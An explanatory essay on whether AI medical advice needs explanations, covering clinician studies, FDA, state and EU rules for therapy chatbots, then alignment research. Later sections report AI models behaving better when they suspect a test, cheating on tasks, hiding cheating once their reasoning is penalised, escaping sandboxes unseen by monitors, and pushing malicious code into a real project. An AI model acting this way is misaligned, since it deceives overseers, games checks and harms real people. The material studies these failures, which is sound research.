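A 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI system is wrong, as they should if they give people real understanding. The researchers asked clinicians to diagnose nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, as The Hospitalist describes. The AI predictions came with explanations for 226 clinicians and without them for 231. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a normal model with explanations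 raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop. Yet the explanations showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, as University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports.

Newer experiments with explanations in ordinary language have had mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which people overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. If the AI were right 80% of the time, these rates would give about 3 more good decisions per 100 (0.8 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 2.3 ≈ 3.3). The improvement would come from people agreeing more often with a system that is usually right,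 rather than from recognising its mistakes.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who saw only the AI's predictions relied more on the accurate ones than on the inaccurate ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones, so decisions were no better on average. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2021 psychiatric study by Jacobs and colleagues that suggests explanations also make clinicians more likely to follow inaccurate recommendations.

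But *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations can help people both accept correct advice and recover from incorrect advice. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for American law schools. With explanations from a language model, they agreed with correct AI answers 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answers. They also recovered from wrong AI answers 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

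The type of task may account for much of the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text and find the faulty one. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* reports something similar: in some cases where people without medical training and the AI had both been wrong, the AI's explanation of its wrong answer led them to the right one. But even on the LSAT, people with explanations failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

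The patient can't check the rationale for bike rides in this way, so it will probably make her more confident in the advice whether or not the advice is good. Links to evidence might help more. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. But both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which a patient often needs to do.

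### Explanations for clinicians

Clinicians can make better use of explanations, since they can often investigate the reasons an AI system gives. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine a doctor who has decided on one treatment when a transparent system recommends another. She sees that the system relied partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and changes her mind when she learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic risk she had overlooked. In another case, she might find that the association was a mistake and keep to her original plan.

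If the doctor had deferred to an opaque system in the first case, the patient would have received the same treatment, but the doctor would have learned nothing she could use for her next patient. In the second case, she would have followed bad advice. Lim and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer transparent systems rather than a requirement, so greater accuracy could outweigh it. Their argument also applies only to explanations that closely match how the system works.

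Hatherley and colleagues think even approximate explanations can help. They cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted the parts of an X-ray that had most influenced it. The radiologists were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a smaller gain from explanations among 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

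The way a clinic presents explanations may matter as much as their content. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, or wait thirty seconds, so that they think about the case first. Reassuring explanations seem to be the riskiest. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on how clinicians work with AI, links them to overreliance in some studies. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* reports that when designers showed physicians a simple set of rules that approximated a system for adjusting ventilators, the physicians asked them to leave the rules out. One physician said the rules created a "false" sense of security.

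A therapist could engage critically with a chatbot's advice as Lim and colleagues describe. Suppose the chatbot recommends cycling on the assumption that the patient gave it up because she became depressed. A therapist who knows that the patient stopped because of a knee injury can see the mistake and suggest swimming instead. The patient could also catch this mistake herself, because she knows why she stopped. She is less able to judge the chatbot's claims about depression, so in a useful explanation the chatbot would separate those claims from its assumptions about her and ask her to correct the assumptions.

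## What regulators require of AI advice

A regulator can ask an advisor to get good results, explain the mechanism by which a treatment works, explain the mechanism by which the advisor itself produces advice, give reasons for its advice, or name a person who is accountable for it. Lawmakers wrote rules for drugs and therapists long before chatbots existed, and those rules rarely require an explanation of either mechanism.

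### Drugs and therapists

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" that it works. Congress added this requirement in 1962 and defined the phrase as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The company must also tell the FDA the drug's ingredients and manufacturing process, but it doesn't have to know how the drug works in the body. The FDA's labelling rules require the label to give doctors a summary of the drug's established mechanism or state that the mechanism is unknown, as lithium's label does.

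States license psychotherapists, but the FDA does not approve the therapies they use. A psychologist usually needs a doctorate and supervised experience and must pass a national exam, and a state board can take away her licence if she is negligent or exploits a patient. Licensing makes her accountable, but the board doesn't check how many of her patients recover or whether anyone knows how her methods work. The American Psychological Association's ethics code also requires psychologists, when a treatment doesn't yet have generally recognised techniques, to tell patients that it is still developing and describe its risks and the alternatives.

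A psychologist could therefore offer a new therapy with an honest warning, while a company would need years of trials before it could sell a new pill. The difference is partly reasonable, because a therapist can change course when a patient gets worse, and a therapy is harder to define than a pill. But licensing offers little protection when a whole profession believes in a treatment that doesn't work, as with debriefing after trauma.

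### Software that a clinician can check

Software intended to diagnose or treat a disease is generally a medical device under American law, so the FDA regulates it. In 2016 Congress made an exception for some programs that help clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exception. The FDA issued the guidance on 29 January to replace a version that was three weeks old. A program has to meet four conditions:

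- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she relies mainly on her own judgement.

To meet the last condition, the FDA suggests that companies describe the program's purpose, its inputs, the general method behind its recommendations, the data they used and the results of studies testing it. The program should also show the clinician the relevant facts about her patient and point out any missing data. For example, it might list treatments for kidney failure and show how the patient's details match the criteria in a published guideline.

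Most of this is a demand for a rationale and results. The FDA also asks for information about the advisor mechanism, but a plain-language summary of the method can be enough, and machine learning is one of its examples of a method. It adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the program applied its logic to the patient. A program that follows a guideline step by step can easily show this. A language model could write an equally clear account without having followed those steps, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition when it had added the numbers another way. The clinician could still compare the account with the guideline to check whether the recommendation fits, but this wouldn't show her how the model reached it.

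A company can still sell a program that fails these conditions, but it will generally have to show the FDA that the program is safe and effective. The law thus accepts a clinician's ability to check the advice in place of FDA review. This makes sense only if clinicians notice bad advice, and in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased models still misled clinicians who were shown explanations.

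The FDA recognises part of this problem. It warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and it doesn't exempt programs for urgent decisions from oversight, because clinicians wouldn't have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may therefore be exempt, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours will not be. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has also added wording about how automated a program is.

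A program that suggests behavioural activation to the depressed patient's therapist, along with other options and the trials that support each one, could qualify for the exception. It could not qualify if it made the same suggestion directly to the patient, because the FDA counts software that recommends treatment to patients as a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. The distinction between clinicians and patients is sensible, since a therapist can look up the trials and judge whether they apply.

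The patient's own chatbot may not be subject to either rule. Commercial chatbots don't fall under the FDA's oversight, according to a September 2026 article in MedTech Dive, a trade publication. The article also cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. A company that tests its chatbot and says it treats depression therefore faces more regulation than one that makes no such claim, even if both give the same advice.

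### Testing a chatbot like a doctor

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, discusses how the agency might review devices that compose their own output. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to take the steps described. The law firm Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

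The FDA suggests rating each function of a device by how independently it acts, from offering information to treating patients without supervision, and by how serious the consequences would be if it were wrong. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy to device makers, gives some of the agency's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, although both only provide information. Automatically prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than automatically starting treatment for a stroke.

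A company can't lower its rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation. The rating may rise if the user is a patient, because patients can't check the output. Advice to go cycling would still probably rate low for most depressed patients, since a mistake would usually waste an afternoon of their time. Advice to stop taking antidepressants would rate much higher. Neither of the rating's two axes depends on how well anyone understands the treatment or the model.

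The most striking proposal is to assess a device's competency, an idea the FDA says was inspired, at a high level, by how physicians are trained and evaluated. Nobody can test a chatbot on everything a patient might type, just as medical schools can't test a student on every case she might meet. The company would start with *benchmarking*, which means giving the finished product a large number of test cases. Innolitics lists ten things the test cases could measure. Three concern safety, such as recognising an emergency, and four concern clinical skills, such as asking the right follow-up questions. Two concern whether the device stays reliable when people phrase things differently or belong to different groups, and one covers systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A device could fail by sounding too confident or by sending everyone to hospital.

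The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA describes five ways to do this, and the least demanding is to run the device on data from past patients. Another is *shadow deployment*, in which the device responds to current patients' cases but nobody uses its output in their care. Companies could also use actors who play patients, ask clinicians to judge the device's output on real cases, or run a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial. Not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the company might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician.

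These are demands for results, but most can be met with weaker evidence than a trial that measures whether patients recover. A benchmark can show that experts approve of a chatbot's advice, which is good evidence in fields where experts know what works. It is less reassuring in psychotherapy, because a panel of experts might once have given a perfect score to a chatbot that offered debriefing to everyone who had been in a car accident. Covington doesn't think the FDA intends to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, so a company that claims its product relieves depression may still need to show that patients improve.

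The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in performance. A writer for Innolitics, who has campaigned for this since 2024, argues that a study before release tests only one version of a model, frozen months before launch. Repeating the benchmarks after each update would help with this real weakness of trials. But monitoring finds harms only after they have begun and can easily miss rare ones. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous reply, clinicians who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

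The discussion paper comes closest to requiring an advisor mechanism where it discusses the models that many devices run on. Developers of these models could voluntarily and confidentially send the FDA information about a model's architecture, training data and known failures in healthcare. The information would describe how the developer built the model, not how the model reached a particular recommendation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that with generative AI it is no longer possible to see completely "under the hood".

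Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported the two axes but asked for clearer criteria, so that a small difference in how a company describes its device wouldn't greatly change its regulatory burden. It also didn't want the FDA to presume that software for patients is riskier. According to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, provider groups want developers, not doctors, to be responsible for how well these devices work, because developers are best placed to evaluate them.

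The Chamber also objected to the word "competency", which it thinks implies that a system has human-like or general competence. It would prefer companies to test the specific tasks that a device is meant to perform. This is a good objection to treating a chatbot's exam like a doctor's. Examiners have long experience with people who pass medical exams, so they can infer that a doctor who passes can probably also do many related things the exams didn't cover. They have much less experience with language models that pass.

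Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. American states, not the FDA, decide who may practise medicine, so neither may have clear authority over an exam for AI doctors.

### What the FDA has allowed so far

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices containing AI, but none that used generative AI. It had therefore authorised no generative AI device for mental health. A borderline case is UpDoc's product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which talks to patients by voice. The conversation follows a fixed protocol, and Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes the voice AI's role as limited.

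The FDA has let a few companies treat patients with devices it has not authorised, through a pilot called TEMPO. Under the terms in the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, companies can ask the agency not to enforce its usual authorisation requirement while they provide care under a new payment scheme in Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. Their devices must support treatment that a clinician supervises and must not pose a potentially serious risk. The FDA asks for data that give reason to expect a benefit, goals for patients' outcomes, and a plan to collect results. It expects companies to apply for authorisation later using those results.

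Two of the first four participants work in mental health, MedTech Dive reports. Limbic's AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone, with a clinician overseeing it. SonderMind's app is for use alongside therapy or medication, but not for people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania or PTSD. Limbic's sessions last 20 minutes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*.

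TEMPO therefore relies on an accountable human at first and on results later, and it doesn't require a treatment mechanism. The results will be much more informative if someone measures similar patients who didn't use the service. Companies can also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethical review of research. If the agency agrees, it should make sure patients still learn that they are trying something unproven.

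### States that require a human, and one that counts cases

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The Illinois law, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for work such as scheduling, billing and notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, talk to clients in a therapeutic way or detect their emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

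This is purely a requirement that a human be accountable. A chatbot would still be illegal as a therapist in Illinois if it did better than therapists in ten large trials, or if engineers could explain its every computation. Limbic's phone sessions would seem to be illegal there too, even with a clinician overseeing them, because the AI talks to the client directly. The law makes exceptions for religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A book that recommends bike rides is therefore legal, but it is less clear how the law applies to a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same advice when a user says she is depressed.

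Utah has taken nearly the opposite approach to some prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October. An AI from Nolla Health can write new prescriptions for acne, from a short list of topical products, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and for later patients checks a weekly sample.

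The idea resembles the supervised practice that new therapists complete before working alone. The AI's record justifies the approach, so nobody has to explain how the AI chooses a cream. But the number of patients doesn't show how well the AI performed, so the approach works only if the state delays the next stage when physicians find too many mistakes.

The number of cases reviewed also limits what the record can show. If physicians found no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 3%. After 500 cases without a serious mistake, the limit would be about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable when the mistake is choosing the wrong cream and irritating the skin, but it would be far too high if the mistake were a therapy chatbot encouraging someone's suicidal thoughts. A state that wanted to copy Utah's stages for therapy would therefore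 need many more cases in each stage.

### Explanations under European law

European law goes further in requiring explanations, but mainly for decisions about people rather than advice to them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found she was not creditworthy enough.

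The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in using her data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

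The ruling requires part of the advisor mechanism, in a form that an ordinary person can use. The word "actually" rules out a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The ruling could therefore help a patient whom a clinic's program had moved to the back of the queue for mentioning suicidal thoughts, but it wouldn't help someone who only wants to know why a chatbot suggested cycling.

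Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which can include medical devices. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limits, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Developers could satisfy much of this with test results and a clear manual. The article doesn't require them to trace every output through the model, and it doesn't mention treatment mechanisms.

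Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This mostly requires it to give a rationale. The systems covered include those that sort emergency patients and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. Article 86 does not cover therapy chatbots that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

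The EU has postponed Article 13 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of Article 86 before December 2027.

### Whether the rules treat people and AI alike

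None of these rules requires a treatment mechanism from either people or AI, so the charge of holding AI to a standard that psychotherapy fails doesn't apply to regulators. They do treat AI differently in what they ask about results, the advisor mechanism and who is accountable.

A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression must generally prove to the FDA that it is safe and effective, while a licensed therapist doesn't have to prove anything about her results. This difference is older than AI. American law has long regulated products by requiring evidence and people by requiring licences, and chatbots are products that do some of a therapist's work. One reason the FDA gives for some of its stricter proposals is that patients can't check what a device tells them. This is a reason to regulate software for patients more strictly than software for clinicians. It is a weaker reason to regulate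 chatbots more strictly than therapists, because patients can't easily check what a therapist tells them either.

According to the preamble of the EU AI Act, the transparency required by Article 13 should address concerns about the opacity and complexity of some AI systems. The preamble doesn't cover whether the people who would otherwise make these decisions are opaque too. A rule that applies to both people and AI systems can avoid that question. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the applicant specific reasons on request, whether a loan officer or a program made the decision.

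Illinois treats people and AI most differently and gives the least complete reason for doing so. The stated purpose of its law is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. That is a good reason to keep untested chatbots away from patients with serious problems, but it doesn't explain why no test could ever qualify a chatbot, when a person can qualify by passing an exam and working under supervision. The law would be easier to defend if it specified what evidence would be enough, even if no chatbot yet met that standard.

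## What alignment researchers need to know beyond results

If a therapy chatbot had done well in large trials and was still being monitored, most patients would have enough reason to rely on it. Alignment researchers also think about more capable systems, which might advise a health service on its ten-year budget or a company on how to train its next model. They doubt that good results alone could justify relying on such a system, for reasons that don't apply to lithium.

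### How a good record can mislead

Training rewards a system for what it does, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. A company might want its chatbot to make people well, but training might produce one that chooses whatever keeps them talking. In a four-week trial, users who talk more may also schedule more activities and feel better, so this chatbot does as well as one that aims at their health. The difference appears only when a user has recovered and would be better off deleting the app. Researchers call a system *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers or users didn't intend. The term doesn't imply that the system wants anything, only that its choices consistently lead towards some result.

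A trial predicts what will happen in ordinary use only if the system acts the same way in both, and a system that can tell them apart may not. This could happen without any plan to deceive. If training rewarded caution mostly in situations that looked like tests, the system might have learned to be cautious only in those situations.

Other advice takes too long to judge. A health service can't wait ten years to see whether a ten-year plan works before deciding to adopt it, and by the time the results are in, it may have closed clinics that it can't easily reopen. Even an excellent record on questions with quick answers may not show how well the advisor handles questions that take years to answer.

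These worries are about the advisor mechanism. Even if researchers discovered exactly how behavioural activation relieves depression, a patient still wouldn't know whether her chatbot recommends bike rides because they help or because users who log their rides open the app more often. The example of lithium doesn't answer these worries, because lithium has the same effect inside a trial and outside it and has no aims that could differ from the doctor's.

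Plans with slow effects are a partial exception, because people who understood how a ten-year plan would work could predict its results themselves. Therapists manage without that understanding because their patients' symptoms usually change within weeks or months, so treatments can be tested in trials instead. When people can neither understand a plan nor test it, they have to rely mostly on the AI advisor, and its reasons for choosing the plan matter a great deal.

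### A therapist who behaves well only under supervision

Human experts can cause the same problem. If a trainee is attentive in the sessions she records for her supervisor and careless in the others, the recordings are good evidence only of how she works when she is recorded.

People seem to work differently when someone is checking. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during inspectors' visits with patients admitted in the weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the first group had died, compared with 7.21% of the second. The difference is small for any one patient, about one fewer death per 560 admissions, but it suggests that staff worked differently during inspections.

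The profession has ways to detect a dishonest therapist. Supervisors know the usual motives for neglecting or exploiting a client, which tells them roughly where to look. Clients complain, colleagues gossip, and the therapist has to keep up the act for her whole career. A health service can also send actors who pretend to be clients. If 100 actors visit a therapist and she treats them all well, the service can rule out, with 95% confidence, that she mistreats more than about 3% of her clients. But if she recognised 96 of the actors and behaved well because of it, only the other four visits were informative, and the service can rule out only a rate above about 53%. Anyone who learned this about a therapist would want more evidence than her test results, so it isn't a double standard to want more than test results from a model that can recognise a test.

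### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that someone is testing it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, tests models before companies release them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

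A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and a model that considered it everywhere, including in ordinary use, might behave the same everywhere too. The 96% would be much more worrying if the rate in ordinary use were far lower, as it was for an earlier generation of Claude models. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that those models had suspicions they did not express in 16% of safety tests, 26% of coding benchmarks and less than 1% of normal use.

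Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which the company said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). This is a serious admission because it could cast doubt on the model's otherwise good results. In a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Some of that improvement could be due to the model suspecting a test.

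It is unclear how much evaluation awareness affects Mythos 5.2's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for estimating neither the size nor the direction of the effect. The company reported that in 43% of its automated audits, the model's internal states suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But a model that suspects a test could become more careful, or it could become reckless because it thinks nothing is at stake.

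A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that it could cheat on. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a developer who relied on an obvious test of Fable 5.2 would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold.

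An example of recklessness comes from an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project that belonged to real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

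Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, since a model that mistakes ordinary use for a test could behave the same way and do real damage. Good behaviour deserves less weight than bad behaviour when a model suspects it is being tested.

Developers can look for evidence beyond test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Besides tests, it relies on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, and the company's knowledge of how it trained these models. Knowledge of how training shapes a model is partial knowledge of the advisor mechanism. One limitation the report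 lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

### Reading what a model writes before it acts

If tests can't determine how a model will behave, someone could monitor it in use. Companies often have one AI system check another's actions and chain of thought. AISI uses the term *monitorability* for how well such checks can catch a misbehaving system.

The experiments with hints found that chains of thought often leave out what influenced an answer. OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes they don't have to be faithful, as long as a reader can tell from them whether the model is about to do something harmful. A supervisor who reads a chatbot's reasoning needs to notice if it is working out how to stop a user from leaving, but she doesn't need to know everything behind its suggestion to go cycling. This goal is more realistic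 than complete faithfulness, but it still requires the model to write down the reasoning that would reveal the harm.

Models are becoming less dependent on writing down their reasoning. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at controlling what it writes while reasoning, and called this weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them they were being monitored.

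AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Researchers had switched off its safeguards and asked for the attempt, so the result shows what the model can do, not what it tends to do. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

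Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these figures, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But a model that can do more reasoning internally needs to write less before it misbehaves, and AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

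### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Another approach is to change what training rewards. *Outcome supervision* rewards a model for its final answer, and *process supervision* rewards it for each step. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Outcome supervision would reward her, although the same trick turns 16/62 into 1/2, which is wrong. Process supervision would mark the step as a mistake even when the answer is correct.

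*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training models with feedback on their reasoning steps and with feedback on only their final answers, using primary-school mathematics. Both methods led to about the same number of correct answers, and feedback on final answers needed less human labelling. But getting correct reasoning as well required either feedback on steps or a second model trained to imitate it. The best methods reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% in earlier work to 3.4%.

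Checking steps also improved the answers on harder problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train a model that scores solutions. Another model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and the scoring model picked one for each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a scoring model trained only on final answers.

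Developers nevertheless later trained reasoning models largely on outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training that mostly rewarded correct final answers. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but found it hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct. It also warned that a model can learn to exploit an automated judge of its steps.

Rewarding a model's reasoning steps can also make them less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks and stated its intention to cheat in its chain of thought. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A company that wants to monitor a model's reasoning therefore has a reason not to reward or penalise its content.

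People can use outcome supervision only where they can measure results, and they lose control over how the model gets those results. Process supervision requires many more judgements, and it trains the model to take steps that its judges approve of, which aren't always good steps. In psychotherapy, the judges' approval would be a poor guide to which treatments work, as it was with debriefing after trauma.

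### Approval before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method meant to prevent a model from learning long deceptive plans. An overseer judges each step by how useful she expects it to be in the long run, and training immediately rewards the step based on her judgement. Later outcomes don't affect that reward.

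Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for how far its users' depression scores fall over eight weeks. The chatbot could cheat by persuading a user in the first week that she is more ill than she thinks, so that her score starts higher and has further to fall. Say an honest opening message leads to a fall of 4 points and a manipulative one to a fall of 9. Ordinary training credits the opening message with the later fall, so it favours the manipulative one. Under MONA, a clinician rates the messages, giving the honest one 8 out of 10 and the manipulative one 5, so training favours the honest one. This works even if the clinician doesn't realise what the manipulative message was for, as long as the clinician thinks it less helpful.

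Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in simple settings, with automated judges in place of people. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, the model earned approval for its tests based only on their quality, so it gained nothing by making the next step easier. This prevented the cheating without anyone having to detect it.

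MONA prevents a model from learning a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. In a game it won against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. An expert who had to approve each move in advance would probably have marked it down, and a program trained only on her approval would have been less likely to learn it. MONA also doesn't stop a model from deceiving the overseer within a single step. If a harmful message looks helpful, the overseer will approve it.

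An overseer can learn from outcomes and change what she approves. For example, a clinician who reads the trials of debriefing can stop approving it. A ten-year plan may offer no outcomes to learn from, but MONA at least removes the reward for early steps that only make later results look good. The overseer still has to understand the advice well enough to judge it, which becomes harder as systems become more capable.

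### Alignment research done by AI

AI systems already do some alignment research, which makes them advisors on AI safety. Two studies from August 2026 suggest that people can rely on them much more for some of this work than for the rest.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, such as deception and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The team could measure each failure, so they could compare methods without knowing how an agent had thought of them. This outcome-based justification is about as good as the measurements.

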